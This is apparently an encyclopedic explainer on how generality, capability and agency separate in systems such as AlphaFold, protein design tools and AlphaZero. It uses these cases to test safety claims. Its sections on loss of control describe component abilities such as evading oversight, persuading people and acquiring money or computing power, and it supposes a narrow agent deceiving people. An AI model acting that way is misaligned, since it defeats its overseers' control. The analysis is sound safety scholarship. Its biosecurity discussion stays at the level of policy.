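# Existing AI systems that separate generality, capability and agency

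## Generality, capability and agency, and safety claims that rest on one of them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do, how well they do them, and how far they pursue a result through their own actions. Researchers usually call these properties generality, capability and agency. People tend to have all three together, so someone who can run a laboratory can also cook, argue and plan a holiday, but AI systems often have some without the others. One program predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist and does nothing else. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject but takes no action until someone asks it another question.

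The distinction between generality, capability and agency matters because many AI safety arguments rest on only one of them. A developer may argue that a system is safe because it does only one thing or only answers questions, while a critic may argue that a system is dangerous because it is so capable or acts by itself. Real systems that have much more of one property than another offer a way to check such arguments.

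Generality is the range of tasks or domains in which a system performs competently. A pocket calculator has almost none, while an office worker who can draft a letter, settle an invoice and calm an angry customer has a good deal. Capability is how well a system performs a given task, usually compared with skilled people. A calculator is better at long division than any accountant, so its capability at that task is very high. Agency is the degree to which a system selects actions over time to bring about an outcome, adjusting as circumstances change. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency because it turns when it meets a chair leg, returns to its dock when the battery runs low and then resumes where it stopped.

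Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. It is easy to confuse with agency, and it depends on how people deploy a system as well as on how they built it. If the owner of the vacuum cleaner sets it to require approval by phone before it enters each room, its autonomy drops. Its agency stays the same, because it still picks its route and steers around the furniture.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe programs with low agency and high autonomy, and the reverse. A program whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs unsupervised in the background all day, has low agency and high autonomy. A program with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show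 that autonomy is a design choice, they imagine a program whose abilities stay the same, with a fixed model, tools and request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and vary only the user's role. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the program suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand. When the user is a consultant, the program writes the plan, does the reading and asks the user for direction.

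One objection to their account of agency is that it relies heavily on the number of tools a system has. A chess program has only one kind of action, moving a piece, but it chooses every move in order to win.

Researchers still use "agency" and "autonomy" loosely. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines them separately, with agency as the purposeful pursuit of goals and autonomy as independence from human intervention. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" "almost interchangeably" because its experiments vary only autonomy. *Active Inference* (2026) criticises the use of autonomy scales as shorthand for agency, and argues that a single scale hides the several dimensions of autonomy. Readers of a safety claim about "agents" therefore have to work out which property the writer means.

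### Four techniques behind the systems

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a board position, into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train one, engineers choose a way to score its outputs, run it on many examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the score. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, and its developers often cannot explain in detail how it reaches an answer.

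A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. It produces text by choosing a likely one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. Because its training text covers nearly every subject people write about, a model that predicts this text well develops many different skills.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over time.

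Search means trying possible sequences of steps and comparing where they lead before choosing one. A chess program searches when it examines a move, the replies to that move and the answers to those replies. The possibilities multiply so fast that many modern programs use a neural network to choose which sequences to examine.

Reinforcement learning can reward results that arrive only after many steps, which favours agency. Text prediction favours generality. Search adds capability when the system is used, but requires more computation. Developers combine these techniques freely, so none of them alone determines a system's profile, meaning its combined position on generality, capability and agency.

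### Three ways of grading systems

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify AI systems on a grid. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a much-disputed term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The rows are levels of performance, their word for capability. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Their classifications date from September 2023.

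| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
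| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The bottom row holds AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and two game players, AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is one row above, among systems that beat 99 per cent of skilled players. A general system is assigned the level it reaches on most tasks, so a chatbot could write short essays at the Competent level and still count as Emerging because its mathematics and factual accuracy lagged. The right-hand column is out of date because general models have improved enormously since 2023. The left-hand column is still accurate and shows that a system can reach the top performance level with very little generality.

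Autonomy has a separate scale in this scheme, running from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. A fully self-driving car would be a level 4 or 5 narrow system in their grid, but an examiner might still want a learner to take the driving test in an ordinary car.

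The scale is limited as a measure of agency because it measures how much of a job people hand over and has no separate axis for the pursuit of goals. Its top level is called "AI as an Agent" but means full autonomy. Morris and colleagues list scientific discovery with AI, such as protein folding, one level below, under "AI as an Expert", although AlphaFold only takes in a protein's sequence and returns a structure.

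Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, started from agency instead. They compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and identified four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the power to change an environment. Its level depends on how much the system can alter and on whether the environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated" (the system affects the world through people). Goal complexity ranges from no goal, to a single goal pursued directly, to goals that the system must break into many subgoals and balance against each other. Generality is the range of roles and tasks a system can handle. They then scored four systems on these properties.

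| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without oversight, though people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. Its efficacy is low because it can change nothing beyond the board. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, could also operate a browser and call other software. Waymo's driverless car moves among other road users, cannot undo its actions, and has to balance safety, speed and comfort.

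The table's use is limited because it has no column for capability. AlphaGo is among the strongest Go players, yet it has the lowest score in three of the four columns. The scores for goal complexity are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. Level 3 requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this once goals become complex enough. ChatGPT-3.5 still scores higher on goal complexity than AlphaGo, which works towards one outcome for a whole game. The column seems to measure how complicated a request a system can handle more than how steadily it pursues a result.

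They recommend reappraising systems regularly because a profile describes a system as configured, and extra tools, memory or a new kind of deployment can change that profile while the underlying model stays the same. For example, a developer's claim that "this model is not an agent" can stop being true within a week if a customer connects the model to a browser.

In the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building AI that can replace people across the board and draws the three properties as overlapping circles. The *Executive summary* defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. AGI is the region where all three circles overlap at or above the level of the most capable humans. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre ranks the combinations by risk. The "least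 problematic" systems have only one property. For example, an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is capable. Systems with two properties are more widely useful but riskier, and "will require major efforts to manage". Aguirre also suggests joining limited components into larger systems that people can still monitor.

Aguirre cautions against taking "tool" in this ranking to mean "safe". In his comparison, a chainsaw can cut off fingers, but unlike a pet tiger, it has no inclinations of its own.

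The three schemes differ most on generality, and their differences affect any test of a safety claim. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a component of agency, so a narrow system is less of an agent in that respect. Morris and colleagues and Aguirre treat generality as separate from agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that generality is not explicit in all the definitions they surveyed, and later work has not adopted it as a standard component. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, organise their survey around environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time, and do not include generality. They also note that OpenAI's definition of an agent emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a language model's control over its own process and tools.

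Safety claims are easier to test when generality and agency are defined separately. If narrowness lowers agency by definition, then "it is safe because it is narrow" and "it is safe because it is not an agent" become partly the same claim, and no example could support one against the other. With separate definitions, a program that plays only Go, and plays it to win, is clearly a narrow agent.

Smaller disagreements concern how to classify particular systems. Aguirre places AlphaGo outside the circle for autonomy, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it the same autonomy score as Claude with tools. Aguirre probably means independence in the wider world, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel independence during a game. A table in Keep The Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, as general-purpose AI alongside GPT-4, whereas Morris and colleagues class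 AlphaZero as narrow. MuZero learned video games as well as board games, and whether that makes it general depends on whether one counts games or kinds of activity. "Narrow" has no agreed boundary, which is a problem for any argument that depends on the term.

### The claims

A single-property safety claim holds that a system is safe, or dangerous, because of its generality, its capability or its agency alone. In their bluntest form there are five:

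- A narrow system is safe, because it can do only one kind of thing.
- A system that is not an agent is safe, because it only returns answers and people decide what to do with them.
- A weak system is safe, because it cannot achieve much even when it acts freely.
- A highly capable system is dangerous, whatever its other properties.
- An agent is dangerous, whatever its other properties.

Few careful writers rest a safety claim on generality, capability or agency alone, but many come close. Morris and colleagues hold that the risks of narrow systems at every level probably stem more from human actions, and they consider general systems at the two highest levels the most likely source of many concerns about existential risk. Aguirre's choice of a small language model as one of the least problematic systems relies on its weakness. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Morris and colleagues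 describe it, ties precautions to the dangerous capabilities a model may have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its aims robustly match what people want and its capabilities are significantly limited.

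The plainest recent statement of the reassuring claims is a consensus document published in July 2026, after more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore that May to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The document reproduces Aguirre's diagram. It describes AlphaFold as highly intelligent in one domain without autonomy or generality, and a robotic lawn mower as highly autonomous without generality or intelligence. It calls both "easy to control". A future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver would combine high autonomy with high intelligence, but the document says "it poses a negligible loss-of-control risk due to low generality". It describes systems with all three traits as the hardest to control.

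The judgement about the car is the boldest of these because it rests only on the car's low generality, even though the car is superhuman and acts by itself on public roads. The document presents no test or data for the judgement, and elsewhere it puts narrow systems such as self-driving cars outside its scope. The signatories probably reasoned that a car that can only drive cannot write persuasive messages, copy its own software to another computer or earn money, and that a system would need abilities of that sort to escape human control for long.

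Aguirre proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Their developers would be liable, but the proposal includes exemptions to encourage more limited and controllable designs. A developer could therefore save a great deal of money by showing that a system lacks one of the three properties. Whether the exemption is wise depends on which harms the absence of that property prevents.

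### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The Singapore passage is about one kind of harm, but three kinds need to be considered separately because a claim can be true of one and false of another.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a system for a harmful end. An accident is harm from a system that fails at its task or handles a situation badly. Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The Singapore document's account of loss of control includes both systems that actively undermine control and people who gradually hand it away. Morris and colleagues define misuse more broadly, as something that may be "accidental, incidental, or malicious", so their remark about narrow systems also covers much of what others would call accidents.

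Even if the superhuman car carries almost no risk of loss of control, it can hit a pedestrian when its sensors misread an unusual scene, and a person could send it to deliver a bomb. Low generality doesn't protect against such misuse and may increase the risk of accidents, since a system limited to driving has less knowledge to draw on when something strange appears on the road. The lawn mower is easy to control because anyone can switch it off, but its blade can still injure a child who reaches it before someone does.

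A program that only returns predictions is not an agent, so it will not set out to resist its operators. It may still be very useful to someone with bad intentions, and its lack of agency then offers little protection, because that person supplies the goal and the actions.

Low capability may increase the risk of accidents. Morris and colleagues suggest that general systems at the Expert level would probably reduce some risks that weaker general systems introduce, such as executing tasks incorrectly. An incompetent system with permission to delete files or send payments could do serious damage by mistake, although its incompetence also makes it unlikely to escape human control.

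### What a single case can prove

One well-documented counterexample, however unusual, is enough to disprove a universal claim. A single narrow system that does serious harm disproves "every narrow system is safe," and a single highly capable system that is not an agent disproves "no system can be highly capable without being an agent."

A single narrow system that causes serious harm disproves the claim that narrow systems are safe, but narrow systems may well still be safer on average than general ones. The example shows that the probability of serious harm from a narrow system is above zero, but not that it is as high as the probability for a general system. A regulator deciding whether to favour narrow systems needs to compare the two probabilities, and one example is not enough to do that.

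AlphaFold shows that a system can be very capable without being an agent, but it doesn't show whether developers who push for capability will usually end up with agents. Capability and agency could still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though some tall people are thin. Morris and colleagues describe their levels of autonomy as correlated with their levels of AGI, because more capable systems make it practical to hand over more of the work. A longer list of systems like AlphaFold also wouldn't show what usually happens if its compiler had picked them for having one property without another, because the list would leave out the ordinary cases.

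Cases that fit a claim are weaker evidence than cases that contradict it, partly because real systems usually lack more than one of the properties. AlphaFold is easy to control, but it is both narrow and not an agent, so its good behaviour is not evidence for narrowness in particular. The lawn mower is both narrow and weak. Isolating the effect of narrowness requires a system that is narrow but also capable and goal-directed. The imaginary car is therefore the most informative of the Singapore examples, and real game-playing programs and driverless cars are worth close study. Pairs of systems that differ in only one property are better still. The closest to this is a single language model with and without a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model memory, tools and a repeated cycle of planning and acting.

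The evidence is also uneven across the three kinds of harm. Accidents and misuse have already harmed people and are documented in crash reports and court files. Loss of control in the full sense has not happened. According to the Singapore document, AI capabilities in July 2026 were still insufficient for it, but there was growing evidence of the component abilities, such as evading oversight, persuading people, mounting cyberattacks and acquiring money or computing power. No existing system can therefore escape and disprove the claim that narrowness prevents loss of control. Existing systems can show only whether a given profile leaves room for some of the component abilities. For example, a narrow agent that deceived people in pursuit of its goal would be evidence that its profile does.

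## AlphaFold and other protein models: superhuman in one domain, not agents

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, is the usual example of a system with very high capability but little generality or agency. The Singapore document calls it easy to control. Whether such a system is also harmless depends partly on how it works and partly on who can use it.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known shapes, compared with billions of known amino-acid sequences. AlphaFold predicts the missing shapes from the sequences.

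### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

A user gives AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, a protein's sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Ordinary search software then looks through databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. One of these databases covers more than 2.2 billion sequences. The table, which biologists call a multiple sequence alignment, contains evidence about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a compensating change in the other, so two columns that vary together probably represent positions that are close together in space. The software also looks for known structures of related proteins and adds any it finds.

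The main part of the neural network, the Evoformer, works on two arrays of numbers. One represents the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, representing how the two are placed relative to each other. The Evoformer has 48 blocks in a row, and every block updates each array using the other. The pair entries also have to be consistent, because for any three amino acids A, B and C, the distance from A to C cannot be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Jumper and colleagues built this geometry into the network by having it update each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that the pair forms with a third amino acid.

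A second part, the structure module, turns the pair information into positions. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a location and an orientation. They all start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly shifts and turns them until they form the protein's backbone. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. The module can break the bonds between neighbouring amino acids as it works, so that it can correct one stretch of the chain without moving the rest. A conventional physics program repairs the bonds at the end.

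The network then takes its own output as extra input and runs again, which is called recycling. To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained additional structure modules that read out a provisional structure after every block. Four passes through 48 blocks gave 192 snapshots for each protein. The final structure of one fairly easy protein appeared within the first few blocks, but for a very hard one, the network rearranged large pieces several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

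The result is a list of atomic coordinates, with a confidence score for each amino acid. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.76, so the scores are informative but far from perfect. The software runs five separately trained versions of the network and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. For a protein of 384 amino acids, one version takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

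Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on experimentally determined structures released by April 2018. To calculate the main measure of error, they aligned the predicted structure with the true one so that a single amino acid matched in position and orientation, then measured how far every atom was from its correct place. They repeated this for each amino acid, capping large errors, and training adjusted the weights to reduce the total. They then used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 further sequences, and trained a new network on a mixture of these predictions and the experimental data, which made the final system considerably more accurate.

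### Why it is not an agent

AlphaFold has no environment to act in, because nothing outside the program responds to what it computes. It makes one prediction and stops, so it doesn't take a sequence of actions. It also doesn't steer towards an outcome. Nothing in the program changes if a biologist throws the prediction away or uses it to design a medicine.

AlphaFold's training procedure reduced its error by changing the weights, but the finished program does not pursue error reduction as a goal. Its weights are fixed and it has no access to the true structure, so it can't measure its error on a new protein or work to reduce it. The confidence score it outputs with the coordinates is only an estimate of their accuracy.

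AlphaFold gains no new information about the protein during recycling, though this process of improving a draft over several passes is a better candidate for goal pursuit. Each pass receives only the original input and the previous draft, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair gains information about the room. A game-playing network also computes an output from an input, but its move changes the board it receives next, while AlphaFold's predictions do not change the proteins it receives next. AlphaFold was also trained differently. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) points out that DeepMind had used reinforcement learning for its Go program but not in any published version of AlphaFold.

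### The blind test of 2020

The evidence for AlphaFold 2's capability comes mainly from CASP14, the 14th round of the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. They send research groups only the sequences, and the groups typically have three weeks to return predictions. Because nobody can train a program on the answers, CASP is a much stronger test than a benchmark that has been online for years. According to Bouatta and colleagues, the targets are also harder to predict, on average, than proteins picked at random.

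AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. For all atoms, including side chains, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5. These errors are root-mean-square deviations, calculated by laying the predicted structure over the experimental one, squaring the distance between each pair of matching atoms, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Jumper and colleagues leave out the worst 5 per cent of amino acids in each protein, which is probably why Bouatta and colleagues give a higher median of 1.6 for the backbone. The lead over other methods is large with either figure.

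CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The first AlphaFold scored 68.5 two years earlier. On proteins with no detectable relatives among the known structures, the best median rose from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 did poorly on five of roughly 100 targets. Three of these were parts of larger complexes, and it had learned to predict the structures of single proteins. Experimenters had determined the other two structures by nuclear magnetic resonance, which may be less accurate than the X-ray crystallography behind most of the training data. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the input alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

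Morris and colleagues label AlphaFold "Superhuman", which is accurate but slightly odd because its rivals at CASP were other research groups' programs. AlphaFold 2 came close to matching laboratory experiments, a more demanding standard, for most proteins and failed for a few. Bouatta and colleagues add that predicting a structure does not explain how a protein folds. They compare the program to a powerful new experimental technique.

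Wrong predictions can cause accidental harm, as when a chemist trusts a wrong structure and spends months on a useless drug candidate. The harm is limited because laboratory tests come before any patient takes the drug, and the confidence scores are often low when a structure is wrong.

### Newer models and protein design

In 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3, which extended prediction from proteins to their combinations with DNA, RNA and small molecules (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). Most medicines are small molecules, so a chemist can use AlphaFold 3 to predict how a possible drug would sit in its target.

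In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) presented its Drug Design Engine, a set of models for predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. The engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, where the examples least resemble the training data. On 334 pairings of an antibody with its target, it produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3. It also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, and it can outperform the standard physics-based calculation without the experimental structure that calculation requires. Given only the sequence of the protein cereblon, it located a hidden binding site that experimenters had just discovered, after 15 years in which drug developers knew of only one main site. The comparisons with AlphaFold 3 use difficult and unfamiliar cases, so the difference on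 ordinary proteins is probably smaller.

The engine is proprietary. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, notes that Isomorphic Labs does not give outsiders access to its latest models and attributes the gains partly to private data. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and described combining the engine with its own AI agents. The company's drug candidates had not yet entered clinical trials.

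Structure prediction programs take an existing protein sequence and return its shape, while design programs propose new proteins that may have a property a researcher wants, such as attaching firmly to a certain target. The Nobel committee recognised both kinds of work in 2024, honouring David Baker for protein design and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for structure prediction, according to Princeton University.

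Design tools are improving steadily. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software in December 2025. It works at the level of individual atoms and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Teran also reports that some proteins designed with the RFdiffusion family bind their targets about as tightly as antibodies used in medicine. Many designs still fail, and Yassif, Teran and Palmer write in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that developers are still working on reliably predicting which ones will work as intended.

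A protein design program is somewhat closer to an agent than AlphaFold is, because its output has to meet an aim. But the researcher sets the aim, decides which of the proposed proteins to make in the laboratory and judges the results. The program gets no feedback on whether a protein worked, and it produces another design only if someone runs it again.

Design tools matter more for misuse than prediction tools because they can propose new molecules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction. It concentrates on tools that contribute to design, engineering and experimental planning, and excludes many that only classify or interpret. The distinction is imprecise, since a prediction about a dangerous organism can itself be sensitive.

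### The RAND and CLTR risk index

The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools in September 2025. CLTR had already described such tools as "narrow but highly capable" and argued that they would probably need different measures from general models.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. The researchers found 1,131 tools through literature searches, expert suggestions and a targeted search. They judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 of these to cover a variety of tasks and designs. They gave each of the 57 a composite score based on how far its capabilities could serve misuse and how mature and available it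 was.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they warrant case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 61.5 per cent of the Red tools were fully open source, which works out to eight of the 13.

The 57 tools were selected from the frontier, so the index does not show that almost a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. It also does not show that the thousand or so tools the researchers left unscored are safe. Its ratings are expert judgements of what a tool could contribute, not estimates of how likely an attack is or records of past harm. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the index does not name the 57 tools, probably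 to avoid directing malicious readers to them, so the public can't check individual ratings or know whether any version of AlphaFold is included. The dashboard also notes that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category.

### Loss of control and misuse

Protein models support the claim that a system which is not an agent poses no risk of loss of control by its own actions. How AlphaFold works is better evidence for this than its good safety record, which its narrowness might also explain. To evade human control, a system would have to respond to an attempt to stop it or act in advance to prevent one, and AlphaFold does nothing between requests. Adding more kinds of prediction would not change that. Isomorphic's models already cover more molecules and tasks than AlphaFold 2, and the prediction models still have no way to resist their operators. The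 company's agents differ because they can decide what to do with a prediction.

The risk index shows that a narrow system can be dangerous without being an agent. Experts examined 57 such tools and were seriously worried about the possible misuse of 13, which did not need goals or broad abilities to cause that worry. No one has documented an attack that depended on one of these tools, so the index is evidence of a capacity for serious harm, not of actual harm. Like a sealed vial of poison, a tool with that capacity would not normally be called harmless.

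A program that returns coordinates or candidate molecules injures nobody by itself. A person has to want to do harm, know what to ask for, make something physical and get it to work. Defenders of these tools can therefore argue that the hazard lies with the user, which is a good reason to direct police work and laboratory security at people. But every case of misuse involves such a person, so this argument does not show that the tool adds nothing to the harm. How much it adds is an open question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk overall.

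Laboratory skill is the strongest part of the defence. Teran describes the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can carry out as a significant constraint, and reports that automated laboratories can run particular workflows but can't handle the range of tasks that a human researcher does. This protects best against novices and much less against trained biologists, who already have the skill and are best able to use a specialised tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) similarly says that specialised tools may extend what skilled people can do, while language models widen access. The constraint may also weaken, because experts whom Teran interviewed expect systems within two to five years that design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle, which could remove much of the need for laboratory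 expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents can already begin to operate biological tools.

DNA synthesis is the other physical barrier. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. According to the Belfer Center, existing US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would make screening and identity checks mandatory. Analysts whom Teran cites doubt that comparison with known sequences will be enough once design tools can produce sequences that resemble nothing on the list, and suggest screening by likely function. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found such a weakness in current screening software,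 and that the finding led to work on better detection.

Both barriers reduce the risk, but they depend on suppliers and laboratories rather than on the tool. The same design program becomes more dangerous if laboratory work gets easier and less dangerous if suppliers screen every order, even if its generality, capability and agency stay the same. A developer who relies on these barriers ought to check that suppliers do screen orders and that the laboratory work is still difficult. Manlangit and colleagues looked at 18 laws, strategies and guidelines in the United States and Britain and found none with an enforceable requirement that applies to a protein design before someone makes the protein. They did the study quickly at a hackathon and no lawyer reviewed it, but its finding is consistent with the Belfer Center's account of a system that depends heavily on screening.

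Narrowness also removes one of the usual safeguards. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a harmful request because the request is in words that often reveal what the user wants. A structure predictor receives a string of amino acids, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker might submit the same one. Zakaria similarly says that content filters and refusals were designed for language models and fit biological tools badly. Rules based on computing power have a similar weakness. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says it is an open question how well computing power indicates a biological tool's risk. It adds that many research groups in several countries build these tools, whereas a handful of companies make the leading language models. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) repeats the international report's finding that only 3 per cent of 375 biological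 AI tools had any safeguards.

None of this shows that the tools do more harm than good. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a unit at Isomorphic that will use the engine to design treatments during outbreaks. It also describes work on watermarks that would help DNA suppliers recognise AI-generated sequences. Vaccine designers use the same kinds of model that raise concern in the index. A RAND plan from August 2026, summarised in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), therefore combines protection for sensitive tools and datasets with controls on materials and better preparation for outbreaks.

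Access may matter more for misuse than small differences in generality, capability or agency. AlphaFold 2 and the prediction models in Isomorphic's engine are all highly capable, confined to molecular biology and not agents. Anyone can download AlphaFold 2's code, and no one can recall the copies, whereas Isomorphic can decide who uses its engine and withdraw permission later. But as Teran points out, this control also means that governments and outside researchers may know less about what the closed models can do.

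## AlphaZero and MuZero: superhuman game players that pursue a goal

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi better than any human. It is about as narrow as AlphaFold but works towards a goal, so it is a better test of whether narrowness alone makes a system safe.

AlphaZero grew out of DeepMind's work on Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that nobody found good rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn to do it. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from a database of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself, and AlphaZero extended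 that method to chess and shogi.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and returns a value and a probability for every possible move. Moves that look promising get higher probabilities. The value estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In chess, the input shows where each piece stands now and where it stood in the previous seven positions, along with a few facts the rules require, such as whether a player may still castle. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the software sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.

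The network's initial estimate of a position is often wrong, so AlphaZero checks it with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, runs the network on it, and averages the resulting value into the record of every move along the line. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

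The simulations need a rule for choosing which line to follow. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where:

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, here on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win);
- P is the probability the network gave the move at first sight;
- N is the number of simulations that have already chosen a move from this position;
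- n is the number of those that chose this particular move;
- c is a number that sets how much weight exploration gets.

Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

Suppose that c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has a Q of 0.60, a P of 0.2 and 80 visits. Its bonus is 0.2 × 10 / 81, or about 0.02, for a total of about 0.62. Move B has a lower Q of 0.50, but its P is 0.5 and it has only 20 visits, so its bonus is 0.5 × 10 / 21, or about 0.24, for a total of about 0.74. The next simulation therefore explores B, even though A has the higher average so far. If B's average stays at 0.50 and the search tries no other move, B gets 23 more simulations before its total falls below A's and the search returns to A. If one of those simulations finds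 a strong continuation, B's average rises and the search stays with B for longer.

In practice, c grows slowly with the number of visits. In the version published for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, it starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.29 after 800 simulations. After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a move tried only once or twice may have a high average only because of a bad estimate.

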